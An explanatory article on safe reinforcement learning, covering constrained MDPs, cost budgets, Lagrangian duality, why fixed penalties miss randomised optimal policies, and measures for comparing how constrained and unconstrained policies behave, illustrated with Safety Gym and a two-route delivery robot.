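# How safety constraints in reinforcement learning change what a trained policy does

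## Policies, rewards, costs and baselines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in deployment, and identifies driving, healthcare and robotics as fields that need it. These constraints should change what the trained program does. Measuring how much requires comparing a program trained with them to one trained without them.

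In one task from Safety Gym, a set of test environments that OpenAI released in 2019, a simulated robot has to drive across a flat floor to a goal. It has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It earns a small reward for progress towards the goal and a larger one on arrival, after which the goal moves somewhere else. Circles on the floor, called hazards, represent dangerous areas, but the robot can cross them without slowing down. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that hazards often lie in the path to the goal. A policy is the rule that picks the robot's moves. A trained policy that goes round a hazard takes a little longer to arrive than one that drives straight through, so it reaches fewer goals before time runs out.

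The two paths do not show what training made the difference. Perhaps the designer penalized the second robot for every moment in a hazard, or set a limit on its time there and trained the policy to stay within it. Separate software may be correcting the policy's steering at the last moment. Or perhaps neither robot's training took hazards into account. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs of the same method from different starting points (different seeds) end in different policies, so the detour could be luck. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the environments, says that agents without constraints "often" behave unsafely, so an occasional one may still avoid hazards.

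### States, actions and returns

The environment's state at each moment consists of the positions of the robot, the goal and the hazards, and the robot's speed. The robot senses part of this state and takes an action, which here is a pair of numbers for its two controls. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy, written π, maps what the robot observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. An episode is one run from start to finish. In Safety Gym, each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a newly shuffled layout.

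The return is the total reward in an episode. Because both the layout and the policy's choices vary at random, designers compare policies by their expected return:

J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

Many authors discount this sum, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), who introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score their policies on the undiscounted sum.

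Most policies in this field are neural networks, often trained with the policy gradient. The program runs its current policy and records what happened. For each recorded action it estimates an advantage, A_t, which is how much better the rest of the episode went than the average from that state. It then moves the network's parameters θ in the direction of the average of A_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t), which tends to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The cycle then repeats with the new policy. For the simpler robots, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps of experience per cycle and 10 million steps in all, or about 333 cycles.

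A hazard affects that update only through the reward. If the straight line collects more reward than the detour, the update makes the straight line more probable.

Two policy-gradient algorithms are the usual baselines. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, improves the policy as much as possible at each update while keeping the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones. The limit on that distance, called the "trust region", is needed because the old policy generated the recorded experience, which is unreliable for evaluating a new policy that behaves very differently.

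Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, serves the same purpose with less computation. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The training objective gives no further credit for changing the probability once the ratio has moved a set amount, commonly 0.2, away from 1. Both algorithms are designed to keep each policy update small, which doesn't prevent harmful behavior. A PPO policy trained on reward alone will drive through hazards when that earns more reward.

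### Costs and the cost budget

A cost is a number that records unsafe events and that the designer keeps apart from the reward. Safety Gym's default is the simplest possible: c_t = 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe at step t, and 0 otherwise. Adding up costs over an episode and taking the average gives the expected cost J_c(π), in exact parallel to the expected return. The designer then names the highest expected cost that is acceptable, the cost budget d. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the resulting problem:

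maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

When there are several kinds of cost, each can have its own budget. Ray and colleagues combined them all into one cost and set d = 25. In episodes of 1,000 steps, that lets the robot do something unsafe 2.5% of the time on average. The same budget would allow more if costs were discounted. At γ = 0.99, a robot that never left a hazard would accumulate a total cost of only about 100, and a budget of 25 would allow a quarter of that.

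The standard source for the CMDP is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), but the idea is older. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that under such a constraint, the remainder of an optimal plan may not itself be optimal, as it is in ordinary planning. Altman was concerned with delays, losses and throughput, and his controller minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. Ray and colleagues proposed the CMDP as the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning learning by trial and error without unacceptable accidents. Recent work still starts from the CMDP, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same problem in nearly the same symbols.

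They argue that safety engineers already work by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, a level of risk below which further reduction makes nobody meaningfully safer. A budget expresses this level of risk directly.

The main objection to constraints is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there yields an unsafe policy just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human data, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that a cost will carry over between tasks better than a reward, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. They did not test this argument. The objection applies to their own environment, where the first constrained level of the goal task contains a fragile vase that the robot can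 knock about at no cost. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a successor of the task in which eight hazards incur a cost but the vase still does not, so a policy can solve this CMDP perfectly and still knock the vase over.

A budget on expected cost limits only the average across episodes. A policy that spends one episode in forty entirely inside hazards and the other thirty-nine entirely outside them has an expected cost of 25 and meets the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also meet the budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions. Designers who need a stricter constraint can cap the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level, cap the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes (the conditional value at risk, CVaR), or require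 every step to be safe. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that step-by-step limits are hard to learn and that designers often enforce them with a mechanism outside the policy.

### Three things called "safe"

Authors use the word "safe" for a training run, for the policy it produces, and for a policy together with the equipment around it. A claim about one of these provides little information about the other two.

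A training run is safe if few unsafe events happen while the policy is still learning. OpenAI's example is a factory robot arm that flails at random near workers at the start of training because it has learned nothing yet. Ray and colleagues measure this kind of safety by the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With their budget, a run whose average episode stayed within limits has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because a run that alternates between very high cost and none can have the same rate as one with a steady, moderate cost. Standard methods that don't store past experience must also keep having accidents to learn from them, they note, though these accidents hurt nobody in a simulator.

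A final policy is safe if its expected cost is within budget after training, even if it drove through thousands of hazards during training. Costs can also fall in training while rising in new conditions. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained PPO policies to heat and cool simulated buildings, with occupants' comfort in place of safety. One policy was trained with a penalty that increased for as long as comfort fell short of a target. Late in training, its discomfort score kept falling on the training buildings but rose again on four held-out test scenarios.

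A system is safe because of an outside filter if something other than the policy prevents the harm. Examples include a barrier around a robot arm, a switch that cuts the power when a person comes close, and software that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest acceptable one. Chen and colleagues also tested such software, which used a model of the building to replace any setting that would push a room outside its comfort range. At the first evaluation, after about 50,000 steps, discomfort was roughly 150 times lower than for the two policies that had to learn comfort from penalties. That result reflects the policy and filter together. Without the filter, the policy may still choose dangerous actions.

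For a comparison of behaviour this matters a good deal. Two systems can follow identical paths while their policies propose quite different ones.

### Choosing a baseline

Saying that a constraint changed a policy's behaviour means comparing that behaviour with a baseline, which is what the behaviour would have been without the constraint, and there is more than one possible baseline.

| Baseline | What its training maximises | What the comparison shows |
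|---|---|---|
| Reward only | J_r(π) | What the safety demand as a whole changed |
| Reward minus a fixed penalty | J_r(π) − w·J_c(π), with w chosen in advance | Whether a constraint does anything that a fixed fine does not |
| Constrained run with a loose budget | J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, with d too high to matter | How much of the change is due to the limit, and how much to the algorithm that enforces it |

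Reward-only training is the unconstrained baseline in the strict sense. It also shows whether the constraint is likely to matter. If the reward-only policy already stays within the cost budget, the constraint is slack and there is no reason to expect it to change the best policy. Ray and colleagues included reward-only PPO and TRPO to show that their environments were not "trivially" safe. The baseline should, however, use the same algorithm as the constrained method. Neither PPO nor TRPO received any information about costs, yet TRPO's return averaged 44% higher than PPO's on the six environments with the simplest robot. Anyone who compared a constrained version of PPO with plain TRPO would wrongly attribute that gap to the constraint.

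Many engineers would try a fixed penalty first. OpenAI shows its weakness with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, so a designer who fixes the fine in advance does not directly choose the collision rate. In a constrained method, the designer chooses an acceptable rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine (the Lagrange multiplier, λ) until the car meets it. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that, in deep learning generally, a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off and determines the level of safety only indirectly. In one of their examples, searching for the coefficient that would make a network half as dense took seven full training runs.

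Sometimes no fixed penalty coefficient w gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals the limit. With a fixed penalty, every coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Whether trained policies have the same trouble depends on the problem, but comparing against a fixed-penalty baseline with an arbitrary w is not very informative. It is fairer to tune w until the penalised policy has the same expected cost as the constrained one, and then look at what still differs.

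The loose-budget run is the least obvious of these controls, but it is useful because constrained algorithms often differ from plain PPO in more than the constraint. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023), for example, describes a method that trains a policy to imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones. With the constraint removed, the method still clearly outperformed PPO on two tasks in which a robot pushes a box. On those tasks, comparing the full method with PPO would have mixed the effect of the constraint with the effect of a better learner.

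A "task reward" may already include a safety penalty, so it is worth checking what it contains. In the building study, the task's built-in reward gave comfort a weight of 0.6, so PPO trained on that reward was a fixed-penalty run, and Chen and colleagues present it as one. They had no reward-only run, so their results compare a fixed penalty with a constraint but don't show what changes when a safety demand is first added.

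After 400,000 steps, the average overall loss was 0.044 with the filter, 0.047 with the adjustable penalty and 0.050 with the fixed penalty. The three seeds trained with the filter ranged from 0.033 to 0.052, so the choice of seed could affect overall performance more than the choice of method. Only discomfort differed clearly between the methods, by a factor of more than twenty between the filter and the adjustable penalty.

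## What a constraint does to the best available policy

If training always found the policy with the highest expected return among those the designer allows, any change in the best return would come from the constraint alone. Real training falls short of this, but researchers can compare the policies they actually get with predictions from the ideal case.

Take a delivery robot with two routes to the same door. The short route pays 10 but runs past a loading bay, where the robot hits something on 40% of trips. The long route pays 6 and never leads to a collision. Each collision has a cost of 1, so the short route has an expected cost of 0.4 and the long route a cost of 0. One trip is one episode, and the robot makes one decision, at the fork. Its whole policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the short route:

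J_r = 6 + 4p

J_c = 0.4p

Without a constraint, the best choice is p = 1, which gives a return of 10. With a cost budget d, p can be no higher than d/0.4. The return rises with p, so the best policy sets p to that limit. At d = 0.1, the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time and the return is 7.

| Cost budget d | Trips by the short route | Expected return | Collisions per 1,000 trips | Price λ |
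|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 0 | 10 or more |
| 0.1 | 25% | 7 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 8 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 10 | 400 | anything from 0 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10 | 400 | 0 |

The price λ is the return that the robot gives up per unit of cost avoided.

### Slack and binding budgets

A budget of 0.4 or more is slack because the unconstrained robot already meets it, so the best return stays at 10. Behaviour also stays the same if there is only one best policy. But if another road also had a return of 10 and an expected cost of 0.6, reward-only training could settle on either road, and a budget of 0.5 would exclude the more dangerous one without reducing the return.

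Designers often don't know whether a budget will bind. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments on simulated robots in which researchers ran ordinary PPO to find the typical range of costs before choosing their budgets. Without such a run, a designer may pick a budget too loose to bind, see no change in behaviour and wrongly blame the algorithm.

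Tightening the budget can never raise the best return, because every policy that meets a budget of 0.1 also meets a budget of 0.2. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) also proves that the best return is a concave function of the budget, so each further cut of the same size loses at least as much return as the previous one. With two routes, the best return falls by 1 for every 0.1 cut from the budget. If we add a third route that has a return of 9 and needs a budget of 0.2, tightening from 0.4 to 0.2 loses only 1, while tightening from 0.2 to 0 loses 3.

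When the budget binds, the best policy uses all of it. Suppose the robot took the short route only 20% of the time under a budget of 0.1. Its expected cost would be 0.08, and it could increase its return by taking the short route slightly more often. In general, mixing a small share of the unconstrained optimum into any policy with budget to spare raises its return. So if a designer sets d = 0.1 as a generous upper bound and hopes for less harm, the best policy will still have an expected cost of 0.1.

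The best policy averages 100 collisions per 1,000 trips, the most the constraint allows, so nearly half of all 1,000-trip test batches will contain more than 100. A batch slightly over that limit is no evidence that the policy breaks the constraint.

### Why the best policy randomises

In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. No such policy is optimal for the constrained robot. Always taking the short route breaks the budget of 0.1, and always taking the long route earns 6, while randomising between the two can earn 7 within the budget. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optimal policies with problems that have several constraints, but in this example a single constraint makes randomisation necessary.

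An optimal policy needs little randomness. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, cites a bound from Altman's book showing that, with finitely many states and n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. With a single budget, such a policy chooses its action at random in at most one state and always takes the same action in each of the others.

The bound comes from rewriting the problem in terms of how often a policy does each thing. Let x(s,a) be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. Discounted return and cost are then both weighted sums of these shares:

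J_r = (1/(1−γ)) Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

J_c = (1/(1−γ)) Σ x(s,a) c(s,a)

The shares must also balance, since a policy can only leave a state as often as it starts or arrives there. This gives one equation per state. Adding one inequality for each of the n budgets makes the problem a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently at moderate size. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the allowed region, where the number of non-zero shares is at most the number of states plus n. The policy needs at least one action in each state it visits, so it uses at most n extra actions across all the states.

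Neural-network policies trained with PPO also choose actions at random, because training needs variety, so randomness alone is no sign of a constraint.

The best policy can mix the riskiest and safest routes and never take a moderate one, which can look odd to an observer. Suppose the robot also had a middle route with a reward of 6.5 and an expected cost of 0.1, which meets the budget exactly. A cautious person might well choose this route, but the best policy never does, because mixing the short and long routes earns an average reward of 7 at the same average cost.

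The right mixture also depends on where episodes start. An ordinary problem has a single policy that is best from every starting point, but a constrained problem may not. Suppose half of all episodes begin beyond the loading bay, where nothing can go wrong. The budget of 0.1 is an average over all episodes, so the other half can average 0.2. The robot now takes the short route on half of the trips that reach the fork, even though the fork itself hasn't changed. In Szepesvári's own two-state example, the robot must take the safe action with probability (2β−1)/β, where β, above one half, is the share of episodes that begin in the risky state. This probability is one third at β = 0.6 and three quarters at β = 0.8. Two policies can therefore be compared fairly only if both are trained and tested with the same mix of starting points.

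Engineers may not want a randomised policy. Szepesvári concedes that randomisation is hard to justify in applications such as driving, where people ask who is accountable for a decision and why the system made it. Using controlled pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible, but it would not establish who is accountable for them or explain why the system made them.

Requiring fixed actions lowers the return further, by 1 unit in the two-route example and, in the worst case, by the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. It also makes the problem harder to solve. Feinberg showed in 2000 that even checking whether any fixed-action policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. His proof uses the classic hard problem of finding a tour of one-way roads that visits every junction once and returns to the start. It turns the road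 map into a decision problem in which a policy meets the limits only if it follows such a tour.

### Harm continues in some episodes

Under a budget of 0.1, the robot still has 100 collisions per 1,000 trips, down from 400. All of them happen on the short route, where the risk is still 40% per trip. The constraint has made the robot go near the loading bay less often, but the robot is no more careful when it is there. Someone who watched only its trips on the short route could not tell it apart from the unconstrained robot.

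The severity of each accident doesn't change the best policy either, as long as the average cost stays the same. If the short route had a 0.4% chance of a crash that costs 100, instead of a 40% chance of a minor collision, its expected cost would still be 0.4, and the best policy would still take it a quarter of the time. A designer who finds this unacceptable needs a different limit, such as one on the worst episodes (CVaR). Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a budget on expected cost can also cap the probability of failure, if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise. For the original robot, which has at most one collision per trip, d = 0.1 caps the probability of a collision at 10%.

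Collisions stop only when the budget is zero, and a policy can meet that budget because the long route has no risk of collision. If the long route had even a 1% chance of a collision, no policy could meet a budget of zero.

### λ as a price

The standard way to analyse the trade-off is to combine return and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrangian subtracts the multiplier λ from a policy's expected return for each unit of expected cost above the budget d, and adds λ for each unit below it. Once λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc.

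Let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies for a given multiplier λ ≥ 0. For a policy that satisfies the constraint, the Lagrangian equals the policy's return plus a nonnegative term for any slack in the constraint, so g(λ) is an upper bound on the best constrained return. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best constrained return.

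For the robot with d = 0.1, the Lagrangian is 6 + 0.1λ + p(4 − 0.4λ). When λ is below 10, 4 − 0.4λ is positive, so p = 1 is best and g(λ) = 10 − 0.3λ. When λ is above 10, p = 0 is best and g(λ) = 6 + 0.1λ. The two lines meet at λ = 10, where g reaches its minimum of 7. The best constrained policy also earns 7, so the duality gap is zero.

The same λ measures how fast the best return changes with the budget. Raising d from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the robot's best return to 7.1, a gain of 10 per unit of cost. A designer who thinks that avoiding a collision is worth much less than 10 has set the budget too tight by their own standards. If the best policy doesn't use the whole budget, λ is 0, because a larger budget would not raise the return.

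Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for any constrained reinforcement learning problem that meets two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must keep every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The long route satisfies Slater's condition at d = 0.1, but no policy can at d = 0, since costs cannot be negative. The gap in the robot's problem is still zero at d = 0, but the best λ is no longer unique, because every λ of 10 or more gives the same bound of 6.

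The theorem isn't obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. If a robot faces two forks in a row, its probability of reaching a given place is the product of two action probabilities, so averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their returns. The proof therefore uses the shares of time x(s,a). For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their shares, and therefore the average of their returns and costs. This makes the best return concave in the budget, which together with Slater's condition implies a zero duality gap.

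The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the loss is at most (B_r + λB_c) · ε/(1−γ), where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step and λ is the Lagrange multiplier for a slightly tightened version of the problem. They conclude that using a network loses almost nothing, but the bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, λ = 10, and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, it allows a loss of 11 when the highest possible return is 100.

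They also acknowledge that most networks in use are less flexible than the bound assumes, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs one steering angle and a spread around it cannot follow the mixture, turning sharply left a quarter of the time and sharply right otherwise, without sometimes driving straight toward whatever is between the two roads.

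The result can also fail when the designer is uncertain about the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and plans for the worst case. The duality gap can then be above zero, but it returns to zero when the range shrinks to a single value.

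### Fixed penalties miss the mixture

Suppose the designer replaces the budget with a fixed penalty of w per collision. At w = 9.9, the short route has an expected return of 10 − 3.96 = 6.04, slightly more than the long route, so the best policy always takes it. At w = 10.1, its expected return is 5.96, and the best policy never takes it. As w increases, the expected number of collisions jumps from 0.4 to 0 without passing through 0.1.

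At exactly w = 10, both routes and every mixture of them are worth 6. The policy that solves the constrained problem, which takes the short route 25% of the time, therefore scores the same penalised reward as one that always takes the short route and exceeds the budget by a factor of four. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough to solve the constrained problem "the scalarization fallacy". Scalarization means merging several objectives into one number.

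He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well, including always playing rock. But an opponent who can adapt will exploit a player who always plays rock, and only the even mixture is safe from this. For the robot, 25% is the only share at which the penalty should stay the same. Above 25%, the robot exceeds its budget and the penalty should rise, and below 25% the penalty should fall.

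No penalty weight w makes the middle route, with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0.1, the best choice, because it beats the long route only if w is below 5 and the short route only if w is above about 11.7. Penalties fail in the same way in the cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues.

A large enough fixed penalty leads to the same behaviour as a constraint when the constraint is an outright ban and a safe alternative exists. Here, any w above 10 gives the policy that is optimal at d = 0. A fixed penalty also works if a single route at the budget happens to offer enough reward for its cost. If the middle route had a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.1, any w between about 6.7 and 20 would select it.

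Paternain and colleagues write that penalties and constraints trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies whose return cannot rise without more cost. For the robot, this is true only if tied policies count, because penalties single out only the two ends of the front. In their experiment, which has a similar layout, a simulated agent must cross one of two bridges. The shorter bridge is unsafe, and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. For each penalty weight, they found the exact best response with Dijkstra's algorithm, which returns a single path and so picks one bridge. The duality gap vanished and the agent learned to use the safe bridge. A perfect optimiser would presumably have taken the unsafe bridge 1% of the time, but that difference is hard to see at so strict a limit.

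A zero duality gap does not guarantee that Lagrangian training will reach the optimal policy, although *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) states that it does, given unlimited data. A zero gap means only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and Szepesvári's argument shows why a policy that is optimal for the right λ may still violate the constraint. Apart from occasional random exploration, the agents that Girstl and colleagues train always take the action with the highest value after the penalty is subtracted. At the fork, such an agent would take the same route on every trip until λ crossed 10. Whether training can settle on a mixture depends on how the algorithm updates λ and the policy together.

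In practice, penalties are hard to tune even without a demand for exact mixtures. Roy and colleagues trained a character in a game-like arena to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above zero 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward:

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
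|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well |

Any weight would do for looking at the marker because it barely interfered with reaching the goal. The failures may have occurred because no suitable set of weights exists, because the coarse grid skipped over one that does, or because training didn't find the best policy for the weights it had. An engineer who has to choose weights in advance faces the same difficulty in all three cases.

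### Is a constraint just another reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If so, a separate cost is only a convenience, because some reward function could replace it. The zero duality gap seems to support this. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that, by this reasoning, constrained learning appears to be no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers.

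In the two-route example, no reward that depends only on the robot's state and action can make p = 25% the only best choice. Under any such reward, the expected return is a linear function of p, so it is highest at p = 0, highest at p = 1, or the same for every p. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that rewards that depend only on state and action, and not on time, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained ones.

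A designer could get around this by adding a count of past trips to the robot's state. The reward could then favour the short route on every fourth trip and the long route otherwise, which would give the right average without randomising. Szepesvári's claim allows for this because it concerns only problems with the same states and actions. But the designer would need to know the one-in-four ratio before writing that reward, and training was meant to find that ratio.

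He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, although methods built for a single reward remain useful inside an algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty for violating the constraint. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it. Expected reward cannot represent a preference for a 25% mixture over both of the options it combines, because the mixture's expected reward is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed both.

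Ray and colleagues argue for separate costs on practical grounds. They even cite the reward hypothesis as a reason to expect that well-designed cost functions can express a vast range of limits. Like Ramirez and colleagues, they object that a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty gives the desired level of safety, and for the robot a target of 0.1 corresponds to no particular penalty. They add that a penalty which produces a safe policy at the end of training does not guarantee safety during training.

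A budget also sets the same limit on collisions when the task changes. Suppose the reward for the short route rises from 10 to 12. With a penalty of 12 per collision, the robot used to stay on the long route, but now it takes the short route on every trip and has 400 collisions per 1,000 trips. With a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip, it still takes the short route on a quarter of its trips and still has 100 collisions per 1,000 trips.

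That stability can greatly reduce the return. Suppose the short route still yields 10, but roadworks cut the long route's yield from 6 to 1. Under the budget of 100 collisions per 1,000 trips, the robot's return falls to 3.25, compared with 10 without the constraint. Each collision avoided now reduces the return by 22.5, up from 10. With a penalty of 12 per collision instead of the budget, the robot would switch to the short route despite the collisions. That switch is right if 12 reflects the actual harm of a collision, but not if the limit of 100 was there to protect the people in the loading bay.

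## What counts as a difference in behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot has two long routes, one through a park and one along a canal, and each gives a return of 6 with no collisions. A policy that always takes the park and one that always takes the canal have the same return and the same cost, but the robot meets different pedestrians under each. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) demonstrates this in a small simulated world, where two optimal policies earn equal returns in different places.

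Conversely, policies with different network weights can act identically. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, rearranges the weights but leaves every output the same. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini et al., 2026) points out that, because of symmetries like this, distant regions of the space of possible weights often produce the same behaviour.

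Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks, each from a different seed, to copy one optimal driver of a simulated taxi. The taxi has to complete five jobs before it runs out of fuel. To compare the networks, they used a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely it is to get there. They found that 82 networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs. But these 82 differed in which inputs affected their outputs most. Fuel, for example, ranked second in some and third in others. All 100 networks copied the same driver, so policies that learn by trial and error would probably match less often.

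Weights are therefore poor evidence that a constraint changed behaviour. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour measure in *BXRL* as any function that gives each policy a number, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. They prefer measures that depend only on action probabilities in a fixed set of situations, because these need no new test runs. A safety comparison also has to cover where the actions lead, so it needs measures at four levels.

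| Level | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | How much of the task gets done, and at what total harm | Return, cost, cost per unit of reward |
| Pattern of harm | How the harm is spread over episodes and steps | Frequency, severity, duration |
| Places visited | Where the policy spends its time | Distance between state-visitation distributions |
| Choices | What the policy does in a given state | Disagreement states and their consequences |

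### Outcomes

A policy can reduce its cost by doing the task more safely or by doing less of it. Dividing expected cost by expected return, J_c/J_r, helps distinguish the two. For example, two robots might both meet a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip and use the short route on a quarter of their trips. On the other trips, one takes the long route and the other stays in the depot.

| Robot | Return | Cost | Cost per unit of reward |
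|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 10 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| Long route on the other trips | 7 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| Depot on the other trips | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.040 |

The robot that stays in the depot has a quarter as many collisions as it did without the constraint because it does a quarter as much work. Its number of collisions per unit of reward is unchanged.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) includes a similar case. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary. With a cost budget of 25, a version of TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 75, compared with 182 for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, with the same kind of multiplier. But the TRPO version's return was 20, compared with 58 for SAC, so its cost per unit of reward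 was slightly higher, at 3.8 against 3.2. With three seeds per method, that difference could be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the TRPO version did the task more safely. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which enforces the budget at each policy update, had a return of 36 and a cost of 13, or 0.37 per unit of reward.

The ratio of cost to return is not meaningful when returns are close to zero or negative. On a task with goals and hazards, three of the five methods that Eckel and colleagues tested had negative returns. One had a return of −1.57 and a cost of 27, a ratio of −17. Adding a constant to every reward would also change the ratio, even if the policy acted as before. Dividing by the number of completed tasks, such as parcels delivered, avoids both problems as long as the policy completes some. The total cost still matters, because a robot that doubles both its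 deliveries and its collisions has the same ratio.

Some outcomes appear in neither the reward nor the cost. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2022) lets users add outcomes of their own. For instance, a clinician comparing two treatment policies for low blood pressure might also want to know how each affects breathing and mobility.

### Pattern of harm

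Two policies with the same expected cost can harm people in different ways, because unsafe events can differ in how often they happen, how bad each one is, and how long each one lasts. A cost of 1 per unsafe step mixes frequency with duration, since one eight-step stay in a hazard and eight separate one-step visits both add up to 8.

Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of duration called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They illustrate it with an agent that earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside the circle. They draw two paths with similar total costs, but the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps is 8 on one path and 3 on the other.

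Suppose both episodes last 50 steps and have a total cost of exactly 8. In one, the agent enters the circle once and stays for eight steps. In the other, it enters three times, for three, three and two steps. Dividing the longest run by the length of the episode gives 8/50 = 0.16 for the first and 3/50 = 0.06 for the second. The full calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of training to examine. Eckel and colleagues use thirds.
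2. For each episode in that part, divide the longest run of unsafe steps by the episode's length.
3. Take the highest result in each batch of episodes. If the two example episodes formed a batch, its value would be 0.16.
4. Keep only a chosen share of the batches, those with the highest values. The published results use the top tenth.
5. Average the values that remain.

On the hardest version of the circle task, CPO and a variant of SAC that limits CVaR both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for the SAC variant. Each batch held ten episodes for CPO and one for the SAC variant. The highest of ten values tends to be larger than a single value, so the calculation worked against CPO, which makes CPO's lower score more convincing.

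But the final policies ranked in the opposite order. CPO's policy had an average cost of 8.3, above the budget of 5, while the SAC variant's cost was almost zero. EMCC describes the training run, so anyone comparing final policies has to repeat the calculation on test episodes, with equal batch sizes.

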